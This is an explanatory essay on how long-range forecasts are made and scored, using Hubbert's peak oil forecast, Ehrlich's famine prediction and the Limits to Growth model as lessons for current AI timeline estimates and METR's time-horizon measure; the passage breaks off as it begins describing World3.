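# What failed resource and megaproject forecasts teach about AI timelines

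## How long-range forecasts are made and scored, and what AI timelines say now

A long-range forecast estimates, years or decades ahead, when something will happen or how large some quantity will become. Governments and companies rely on these forecasts when deciding whether to drill for oil, build a power station or pay for research. An AI timeline is a long-range forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated ability or have a stated effect. The best timelines give a probability for each date rather than a single year.

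In 2026, the people who study AI timelines most closely disagree by decades. Some expect machines to outdo every human expert in 2027, while others think the chance of having human-level AI won't reach 50% until after 2050. Nobody can check those dates yet, but forecasters have also predicted dates for the end of oil and metals, the arrival of fusion power, the spread of nuclear and solar plants, and the completion of large projects. Many of those dates have passed, and some of the forecasts were far too early and others far too late.

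### What a forecast can be about

Forecasts on the same subject can predict different things. One fusion forecast might give a date for the first reactor that produces more energy than it consumes, while others might predict the price of fusion electricity or fusion's share of the world's power in 2080. The reactor could arrive on schedule even if the predictions about price and share turn out to be wrong.

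Long-range forecasts commonly have five kinds of target. One is the amount of a resource left, such as oil underground, which nobody can see and whose usable portion grows when prices rise or drilling improves. Cost is easier to check if everyone agrees on what it includes. The date of a first demonstration is usually the easiest to settle, because the demonstration has to happen only once, at any expense. Wide use comes later, sometimes by decades, because it requires factories, permits and customers. Effects on society, such as famine or unemployment, are the hardest to score, because other causes move the same statistics and people may act on the forecast and prevent the outcome.

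AI forecasts fall into the same categories. Some are about a first demonstration, such as a computer beating the world chess champion. Others are about an effect on society, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. It would make little sense to count the chess result as evidence against Acemoglu's estimate, though people often make such comparisons.

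### How forecasters arrive at a date

Trend extrapolation continues a measured past rate of change into the future. A model with a ceiling assumes growth slows as it nears a limit, such as the total oil in the ground or the number of possible customers. Expert judgment asks informed people for forecasts through surveys, prediction markets, tournaments or repeated rounds in which they see one another's answers. Reference class forecasting takes its starting estimate from the actual results of similar past cases, called the reference class, and is best known for its use on large construction projects.

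*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes trend extrapolation as the most widely used statistical technique. Its best example is from chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997. Chess has a rating that everyone accepts, but most early AI forecasts were about "machine intelligence" in general, which had no measure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this is why those forecasts did badly.

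It is hard to estimate a ceiling from early growth data. The usual S-shaped curve is y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the date at which y reaches half of K. Long before m, this is almost exactly the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)). Doubling K and moving m one doubling time later barely changes the early part of the curve. Two forecasters can therefore fit the same data equally well and disagree a thousandfold about the ceiling, though their midpoints will be only ten doubling times apart. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has met this problem in its own data. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the problem as one reason to fit a plain exponential, with no ceiling, to AI progress.

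Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025) that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. In 2016 the researcher Andrew Ng drew up a table of AI's abilities that did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. Erdil thinks Acemoglu's estimate has the same weakness. It multiplies the share of American wages that pays for tasks exposed to language models (20%), the share of those tasks worth automating (23%) and the productivity gain on each (about 17.6%), which comes to roughly 0.8%. That is reasonable for AI slightly better than that of 2024, but it leaves out everything that later models learn to do.

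Erdil's alternative starts from the resources a task requires. The human brain is proof that some learning algorithm suffices. Suppose the computation needed to find a good enough one lies, with equal probability for each factor of ten, between what researchers have already spent (at most about 10^30 operations) and 10^45, a physical limit on the search that evolution could have carried out. A thousandfold rise in cumulative computation by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen factors of ten, so the chance of success by then would be 20%. Erdil halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The method can be applied to abilities that no trend line covers, but its result depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 10^35, the same calculation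 gives 60% instead of 20%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events the forecaster gave a 70% chance should happen.

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. For each question, write the probability as a fraction, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all questions is the score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Suppose that three forecasters each give one probability to all of five events, and that four of the five happen:

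| Probability given to each event | Penalty for each of the four that happened | Penalty for the one that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who said 80% is calibrated and scores best. The one who was certain was right four times out of five but scores worse because of the one miss.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster can do this by answering 30% every morning. To get a low Brier score, the forecaster must also tell the wet days from the dry ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. Someone who always put 72% on the correct answer would score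 about 0.08, and someone who always put 68% on it would score about 0.10.

One missed date is strong evidence against a forecaster only if the forecaster was nearly sure. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI ability a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, another gives it 70%, and it doesn't arrive. The second forecaster had allowed a 30% chance of this outcome, so someone who trusted the two equally should now favour the first by only 7 to 3. Had the second forecaster given 95%, the odds would be 14 to 1. Ten independent misses at the original 30% and 70% would make the odds almost 5,000 to 1, but AI forecasts are seldom independent. A person who expects automated programming, automated research and general AI by certain dates usually expects all three for the same underlying reason, so the three dates will tend to fail together.

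A forecast is even harder to score when it gives only a median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A forecaster whose median for AGI is 2040 could be nearly certain that it won't arrive before 2038, or could see a one-in-four chance that it arrives next year.

### Time horizon, the usual yardstick for AI

Many recent AI timelines rest on one trend, based on a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025).

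A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

To measure an AI model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, which is the time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works, since models usually finish far faster than people do. A user can't count on a model to complete every task below its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes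 to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at that pace. The tasks are becoming too easy for the best models, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

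The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. In a METR (2026) note, one of the measure's main authors pointed out that the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Equal multiples also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the tenfold move from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the tenfold move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Small choices about the trend's future shape matter most. In a well-known model from the AI Futures Project, changing a single parameter for how fast the doublings speed up can move the forecast arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

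### The dates people give now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and its forecast arrival date depends heavily on the definition used. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that.

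*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala 2026) reports a later estimate from Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he interviewed Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The broadest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the April to May 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

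| Forecaster | Date of estimate | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
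| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Definitions explain part of the spread. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panelists must then agree that it exists, which could take them a while. The median of 2050 also holds only if the event happens before 2100 at all. The experts' quartiles on that condition are 2039 and 2065, so an 80% chance overall implies roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Even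 odds fall somewhere in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. (Multiplying medians in this way is only approximate.)

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Hassabis wants a system that could derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911, which sounds much like Legg's full AGI. But Hassabis's forecast of two to three years ends in 2029. Legg's estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI, given ten months earlier, puts full AGI in 2031 at the earliest if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 volunteers, recruited mostly through an AI newsletter and its social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, which is a harder target than the panel's but a date twenty years earlier.

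Forecasts also depend on when they are made. The panel answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI's results in mathematics persuaded Patel to abandon an estimate of most of a decade. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks named forecasters' dates under one approximate definition. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, nearly all who revised during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. These reversals suggest that forecasters give too much weight to the last few months of news.

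Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research could keep improving themselves by many orders of magnitude with a fixed amount of computing power and data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not within a few years, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support that estimate. If no such improvement has happened by the start of 2029, someone who initially trusted both equally should favour Erdil by odds of only about 8 to 5, so waiting until then won't do much to settle the disagreement.

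Other forecasts depend on a condition that may never hold. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. A pause would leave that forecast untested.

Recent scores favour forecasters who expected AI to advance quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found superforecasters and the public much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow and company leaders slightly too fast. Eighteen months is a short test for dates that run to 2050, whereas forecasts about energy, minerals and megaprojects can be checked against decades of results. If those forecasts mostly erred in one direction, AI dates would need to shift in the other,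 but if they erred in both, AI dates would need wider margins, which raise the chance of a very early arrival as well as a very late one.

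## Peak oil: Hubbert's forecast of American and world production

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970 and then decline towards zero. It peaked in 1970, and for decades many people took this as proof that the end of a resource could be predicted. Other geologists used the same method to date a peak in world production. But American output began to rise again in 2009, passed its old record in 2018 and has since gone much higher. Hubbert's method was a growth model with a ceiling that turned out to be far too low, even though he dated the 1970 peak correctly.

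### Reserves and the total resource

The total resource is all the oil in the ground, including oil that nobody has found or could afford to extract. Reserves are the much smaller part that companies have found and can extract at a profit with current prices and methods. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* (Jones and Willms, 2018) explains that the industry requires at least 90% confidence to call reserves "proved". The size of reserves changes whenever prices, methods or knowledge of a field change, which is why Project Syndicate's *Has Oil Production Peaked* calls reserves a technical and economic concept and not a geological one.

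Dividing reserves by yearly production gives the number of years the reserves would last at that rate, which can be mistaken for a forecast of when the oil will run out. At the start of 1956, the United States had 30.0 billion barrels of proved crude oil reserves, about 12 years' supply at the previous year's production of 2.42 billion barrels. By the end of 2021, it had produced another 187 billion barrels, about six times the 1956 reserves.

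Reserves grow because companies find new fields and old fields yield more than expected. Before production began at the Hibernia field off Newfoundland in 1997, its developers expected to recover 563 million barrels over about 20 years. The field produced its billionth barrel in December 2016, and the operators then expected to reach 1.6 billion by about 2040. Jones and Willms found the same pattern worldwide. Between 1980 and 2016, the world's reserves, measured in years of production, grew by about half a year every year, even though production rose by more than 50%.

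Some of this growth comes from the way companies and governments report reserves. Laherrère, Hall and Bentley (2022), in *How much oil remains for the world to produce*, call the public figures for proved reserves very misleading. They prefer estimates that include probable oil and assign later revisions to the year the field was discovered. Their complaint about the statistics is fair, but the 12-year figure was still wrong, because the extra 187 billion barrels were actually produced.

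### Hubbert's method

Hubbert knew that reserves were a poor guide, so he tried to estimate all the oil that Americans would ever produce, including past production. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) starts from two facts about any nonrenewable resource. Yearly production must begin and end at zero, and the area under a graph of production over time equals the total ever produced. If a forecaster knows that total and the production so far, the area under the rest of the curve is therefore fixed.

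Hubbert based his total for recoverable American oil on other geologists' estimates. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil had estimated 110 billion barrels for the American land area. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recent production suggested the estimate was low, then added 20 billion for offshore oil. Each rectangle on his graph stood for 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles, and past production had already filled slightly more than two. Because output was still rising and the curve also needed room for a long decline, Hubbert could hardly draw one that didn't peak in about 1965. He then drew a second curve for a total of 200 billion barrels, but even with extra oil equal to eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field, the peak moved only to about 1970.

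A large amount of oil adds little time when production grows exponentially. American production grew by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Growth then slowed, but the country still produced as much oil in the 16 years before 1956 as in the 80 years before that.

Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand. By 1962 he was fitting a logistic curve to the data, and his last long paper, in 1982, included the equation behind it, which Oil & Gas Journal's *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* reproduces. With slightly different letters, it is

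P = bQ(1 − Q/Qmax)

where P is yearly production, Q is all the oil produced so far, Qmax is the total that will ever be produced and b is the early growth rate. While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows exponentially at the rate b. As Q approaches Qmax, the bracket shrinks to zero and production goes with it. The peak comes when Q is exactly half of Qmax, its height is b × Qmax/4, and the decline is a mirror image of the rise. Jones and Willms suggest a rationale for the two factors. Q stands for the size of the oil industry, which finds it easier to expand when it is already large, and the bracket stands for the growing difficulty of extracting what remains.

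No law of physics or geology requires this, though. Oil production depends on prices, taxes, politics and engineering as well as on what is underground, as the physicist Alfred Cavallo pointed out in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005).

### Why the date hardly depended on the total

Solving the equation shows that production peaks ln(Qmax/Q0 − 1)/b years after a starting date at which cumulative production was Q0. If the starting date is early enough, Q0 is tiny compared with Qmax and the −1 makes no practical difference. Raising the total from Q1 to Q2 then delays the peak by

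ln(Q2/Q1)/b

years. Going from 150 to 200 billion barrels gives ln(200/150) = 0.288. With b at 0.06, the delay is 4.8 years, almost exactly the gap between Hubbert's two hand-drawn peaks. Doubling the total would delay the peak by less than 12 years. Cavallo calculated that even 350 billion barrels of easily accessible oil would have moved the American peak only to 1982.

If two curves share the same early history, the height of the peak is proportional to the total, but output long after the peak is proportional to the square of the total. This is because the larger curve peaks higher and later. A third more oil raises that later output by 78%, and twice as much oil quadruples it. The table compares actual production with the equation's results for Hubbert's two totals, with b at 0.06 and the smaller curve peaking in 1965. All figures are in billions of barrels a year.

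| Year | Total of 150 billion | Total of 200 billion | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 2025 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

A peak in about 1970 was therefore weak evidence about how much oil there was. Earlier production data couldn't settle the question either. Cavallo refitted the logistic curve to the American data for 1911 to 1961, the same years Hubbert had used in 1962, assuming totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels. The fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged only from 0.9946 to 0.9991. Hubbert had chosen 170 billion and thought the curve fit was his most reliable evidence, but a total three times as large also fit the data closely.

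He did have other estimates available. Of 14 that experts had published between 1956 and 1961, seven were between 145 and 200 billion barrels, three between 200 and 300 billion, and four between 300 and 600 billion. A reader in 1962 who weighted them equally would have had a range of about four to one for the total. By the formula above, the possible dates for the peak would then span about 24 years, much wider than the range Hubbert published.

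### The American record

American production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, Hubbert's higher curve had put the peak in that year at 3 billion, about 14% below the actual peak. He got the date right only with the curve he had drawn in case his main estimate was too low.

Output then fell for 38 years, apart from a partial recovery in the late 1970s when large new fields in Alaska came into production, and reached a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. The recovery after that came from tight oil, which is held in shale and other dense rocks that don't let it flow. Companies learned to drill sideways through a layer of such rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid, a process called fracking. In *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, Deming (2023) puts production at 4.0 billion barrels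 in 2018, which broke the 1970 record, and 4.5 billion in 2019. The 2019 figure was more than 13 times the value on Hubbert's main curve for that year and more than six times the value on his higher curve. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels in total, and production showed no sign of ending.

US crude oil production has continued to rise, averaging a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). About half of it comes from the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico. By October, the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast 13.9 million barrels a day for 2026, which would be another record, and 14.3 million for 2027.

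These figures also undermine the reasoning behind Hubbert's correct forecast of the American peak. In the logistic model, production peaks when half the oil is gone. Americans had produced 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956 and never more than 3.5 billion a year over the next 15 years, so they had produced at most 105 billion by the end of 1970. That is less than half of what they had produced by 2021, and the final total will be higher still, so production peaked in 1970 for some reason other than reaching the halfway point.

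Cavallo's explanation is mostly economic. Demand was growing by 4 to 5% a year, and oil companies were finding about one large field a year in the 1950s, down from five a year in the late 1940s. Cheap imported oil could fill the gap. Under those conditions it made sense for production from ordinary American fields to stop growing within a decade or two, however much oil the shale held. Hubbert deserves credit for seeing this while the industry still had spare capacity. In 1962 American wells produced 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced another 3.6 million, but state regulators limited output to support prices.

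### How 1970 became a proof

The peak might have attracted less notice if a shortage hadn't followed it. In October 1973 Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States over its support for Israel in that month's war. They also cut production. Prices quadrupled, and drivers queued for petrol. The embargo was political, but it came three years after the peak Hubbert had predicted, and many people took the two together as evidence that oil was running out. In April 1977 President Carter told the country that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world production could probably rise for only another six or eight years. Vincent McKelvey, the director of the US Geological Survey and Hubbert's main opponent, lost his job at the start of 1978 under pressure from the administration.

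Researchers also moved towards Hubbert's view. Estimates of the recoverable oil in the lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii) were highest in the 1960s and then fell by more than half, according to *Modeling the Estimation of Petroleum Resources in the United States*. In *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, Sterman and Richardson (1983) built a computer simulation of the world's oil and tried two estimation methods on the data it generated. Hubbert's method could estimate the total accurately as early as 20 years before the peak in production, while the Geological Survey's method, which compared unexplored areas with explored ones, overestimated it. This test can only show that a method works in a world like the simulated one. After Hubbert's death in 1989, a tribute from the National Academy of Sciences described his theory as a mathematical proof.

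Hubbert's own paper contained a counterexample in Illinois. Glacial debris covers most of the state, so the first geologists to look for oil there relied on the few places where rock was visible. They began finding oil in about 1905 but ran out of places to look within about five years, and production declined for the next quarter of a century. In 1937 companies brought in the seismograph, which detects buried rock layers by the vibrations they reflect. Production reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first. Anyone who drew a single curve through the Illinois data in 1930 would have concluded that the state's oil production was nearly over.

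Hubbert explained both peaks in his 1956 paper, predicted that Illinois would have a third, and wrote that production of a finite resource passes through "one or several maxima". Yet he drew the national curve with only one. Deming considers this the central flaw, because if a second peak can always follow the first, the first can't be used to estimate how much oil is left. Hubbert used Ohio as his example of a state with one main peak and a steady decline, but fracking raised Ohio's production in 2019 above its record from the 1890s.

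The single curve had a better justification than Deming allows. A country has many oil basins, and a surprise in one of them barely changes the national total. Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* lists a large population of fields among the conditions for using the method, and says the lower 48 states had one continuous cycle of exploration across many basins. But surprises average out only when they are independent. Fracking arrived in several basins within a few years, so the surprises all pushed production in the same direction.

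Deming also blames Hubbert's politics, but the evidence for that is thin, and Hubbert's technical assumptions are enough to explain the error. In the early 1930s Hubbert helped found Technocracy Incorporated, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, and Deming thinks this led him to expect resources to run out. Ingebritsen and Manga (2023), in *M. King Hubbert*, report that he had lost interest in the movement by the end of the 1930s because he thought it was going nowhere. The 1956 paper isn't especially gloomy either. Hubbert wrote that the country needn't run short of liquid fuel, because it could make more from other fossil fuels, and he spent much of the paper arguing that uranium could supply far more energy than oil ever had.

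Deming makes a stronger case about the forgotten critics. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez, an oil economist, called estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels too low and cited a government figure of 300 billion as reasonable. McKelvey wrote in 1959 that ingenuity could increase usable resources "to an unpredictable extent". Deming counts both among the optimists in a dispute that goes back to Thomas Malthus, along with the economist Julian Simon, who won a bet about metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Gonzalez and McKelvey were right in the end, but McKelvey's statement gave no date or quantity, so nobody could have scored it. Anyone who used the highest estimates of the time, around 600 billion barrels, in Hubbert's equation would have put the peak in the late 1980s and looked wrong until about 2010.

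### Dates for the world peak

Hubbert applied the same method to the whole world in 1956. He assumed that total production would eventually reach 1,250 billion barrels and that annual production would rise to two and a half times its rate at the time. He therefore forecast a peak of around 12.5 billion barrels a year in about 2000. World production passed that rate in 1966. Jones and Willms estimate that it reached 35 billion barrels a year in 2016, and they calculate that cumulative production passed Hubbert's total in 2011. Their data include liquids separated from natural gas, which Hubbert left out, but that can't account for a nearly threefold difference.

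The success of Hubbert's American forecast encouraged others to forecast the world peak again with newer data. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that world production would peak shortly after 2000 and then decline irreversibly. Another geologist, Kenneth Deffeyes, predicted that the peak would come on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. Some writers also predicted the effects on society, including the engineer Richard Duncan, who expected people to return to the living standards of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy, reviewed these forecasts in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* and found that crude oil production was nearly 14% higher in 2018 than in 2005.

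More data didn't fix the problem. When Jones and Willms fitted Hubbert's curve to world production up to 2016, the match looked very good. It implied a total of about 1,920 billion barrels and a peak in 2001. But companies had already produced 1,423 billion barrels and reported another 1,707 billion in proved reserves. Even if half of those reserves didn't exist, the total would be well above the curve's. Jones and Willms then tried a version in which reserves can grow as technology improves. It also fitted reasonably well, and it gave a total of about 5,500 billion barrels and a peak in about 2052, which they offer only as a rough estimate. The two models fit the same history but put the peak about 50 years apart, entirely because the second lets reserves grow. Jones and Willms quote Adam Brandt's 2010 review of 45 oil depletion models, which found no scientific justification for using any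 of them to predict the year of a peak.

### Was Hubbert right about conventional oil?

Hubbert's defenders say that critics are testing a forecast he never made. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* points out that he assumed the technology of his time, covered only the lower 48 states and never said that the country was running out of oil. The researcher Blair Fix wrote on the blog Economics from the Top Down in 2020 that Hubbert deliberately left shale out of his curve, and that world production of conventional oil did peak, in 2005.

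The point about shale depends on confusing oil shale with tight oil. Hubbert counted oil shale separately, at about 1,000 billion barrels for the United States. Most of it was in Colorado, in rock containing a solid substance that turns into oil only when heated. The shale boom produced tight oil, which is already liquid but can't flow until somebody cracks the rock. Tight oil was part of the underground oil that Hubbert didn't expect companies to recover, not a separate category.

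The assumption about technology is a better defence, and it succeeds for the date of the peak. Hubbert noted that companies were recovering only about a third of the oil in their fields. He expected them to improve, but correctly thought that nothing they did in the next 10 or 15 years would have much effect on the peak. He also rightly expected better methods to slow the decline afterwards. But he drew the curve down to zero, and most readers forgot that it assumed present methods. A forecast with that assumption may be sound for 15 years but worthless for 60. Each improvement in drilling raised the amount of oil that companies could recover, much as algorithmic progress keeps raising what AI developers can do with a given amount of computing power.

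The years before the shale boom are a better test of Hubbert's forecast. In 2000, when fracking still produced little oil, American production was already 2.3 times what his curve showed, by Smil's calculation. Alaska supplied about a sixth of the country's crude that year, and without it production was still almost twice the forecast. Production fell much more slowly than it had risen, even for the kind of oil Hubbert had in mind.

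Fix acknowledges that Hubbert got the height of the world peak in conventional oil wrong by a factor of two. There was more oil than Hubbert thought, but people used it faster than he expected, so the two errors cancelled out in his forecast of the date. "Conventional" is also an unstable category, since deep-water oil was once exotic and is now routine. If analysts class each new source as unconventional because it needs a new method, conventional production will eventually peak whether or not there will be enough fuel.

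Fix tried to repair the forecast by adding 200 billion barrels of shale oil to Hubbert's original total, which produced a second American peak in about 2020 followed by a steep decline. Instead, production set a new record in 2025. By January 2026, in Economics from the Top Down's *US Oil-and-Gas Production*, Fix had accepted that the recoverable total depends on technology and society and that production needn't follow a bell curve. He still expects a second peak, because American companies are drilling fewer wells and can't keep raising the yield of each one forever, but he no longer gives a year. He also acknowledged that a jump in the oil price would lead to more drilling.

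### The high prices of 2026

Prices did jump a few months later, because of the Iran war. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged $69 a barrel in 2025 and $114 in September 2026, and touched $131 on 15 September. Fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and producers who couldn't export their oil had to shut their wells. The EIA estimates that these shutdowns cut output by 10.9 million barrels a day at their worst, in May, and by 4.8 million in September, when attacks also halted a Saudi pipeline that bypasses the strait.

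The oil is still there, and most of it can flow again once tankers can reach it, so none of this is depletion. The high price has increased production in the United States. Permian companies need $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs, and the American benchmark averaged $84 through August, so EIA expects them to produce 3% more than in 2025.

It's hard to say when the shortage will end, because that depends on the war. In July the agency expected world production and trade to recover fully by the end of the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Global oil output to return to pre-Iran war level by year’s end* (2026). Three months later the agency expected Middle Eastern producers to hold back 4.5 million barrels a day through December and 2.7 million in early 2027.

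## Running out of metals and food: The Limits to Growth and the Simon-Ehrlich bet

In the 1960s and early 1970s, other scientists applied reasoning like Hubbert's to food, metals and the whole world economy. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer model in which growth ended in collapse. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive, and he lost. The famines never came and the metals didn't run out, but the bet is much weaker evidence for Simon's view than its fame suggests.

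### Ehrlich's famine forecast

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Many informed people agreed. A year earlier, in *Famine 1975!*, William and Paul Paddock had proposed that the United States stop sending food to countries it couldn't save, including India and Egypt. World population had grown from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 3.35 billion in 1965. After two failed monsoons, the United States was shipping about a quarter of its wheat crop to India.

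The forecast failed mainly because a higher-yielding wheat was already growing in Indian fields. Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico had bred a short-stemmed wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, so farmers could raise yields by using plenty of fertiliser and water. India bought 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Across the world, farmers now harvest roughly three times as much cereal per hectare as in the early 1960s.

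Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, around a hundredth of the number Ehrlich predicted. War or government policy contributed to most of these famines. Sabin (2013) finds in *Betting the Future of the Planet* that food production kept pace with population over the next forty years. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the disaster, because he had said that nothing could, and India had bought the seed two years before his book came out.

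Population growth also slowed. The rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, the year Ehrlich's book came out, and has since roughly halved. In 1994, Ehrlich wrote that the population of 5.5 billion had "clearly exceeded" what the Earth could sustain, and that the best number was 1.5 to 2 billion. The population is now about 8.3 billion.

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster expected technology to keep people fed, so he saw nothing to stop population growth from accelerating. His curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). On such a curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Starting from 3 billion in 1960, it should have reached 6 billion in about 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The actual population reached 6 billion only about six years later than forecast, but in 2010 it was 7 billion.

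Any trend whose doublings keep getting shorter by a fixed percentage also reaches infinity in a finite time. If an AI model's time horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Such a curve may fit the data well for years, but actual growth must fall below it before it reaches infinity.

### The feedback loops in World3

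The MIT team worked for the Club of Rome, a group of about seventy industrialists, officials and scientists. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) describes World3, a model that tracks five quantities: population, industrial capital, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. The model treats the world as one country and all minerals and fuels as one resource.

Two loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more machines for building factories. Other loops work against them. When population outgrows the food supply, food per person falls and deaths rise. Pollution also raises deaths and damages harvests.

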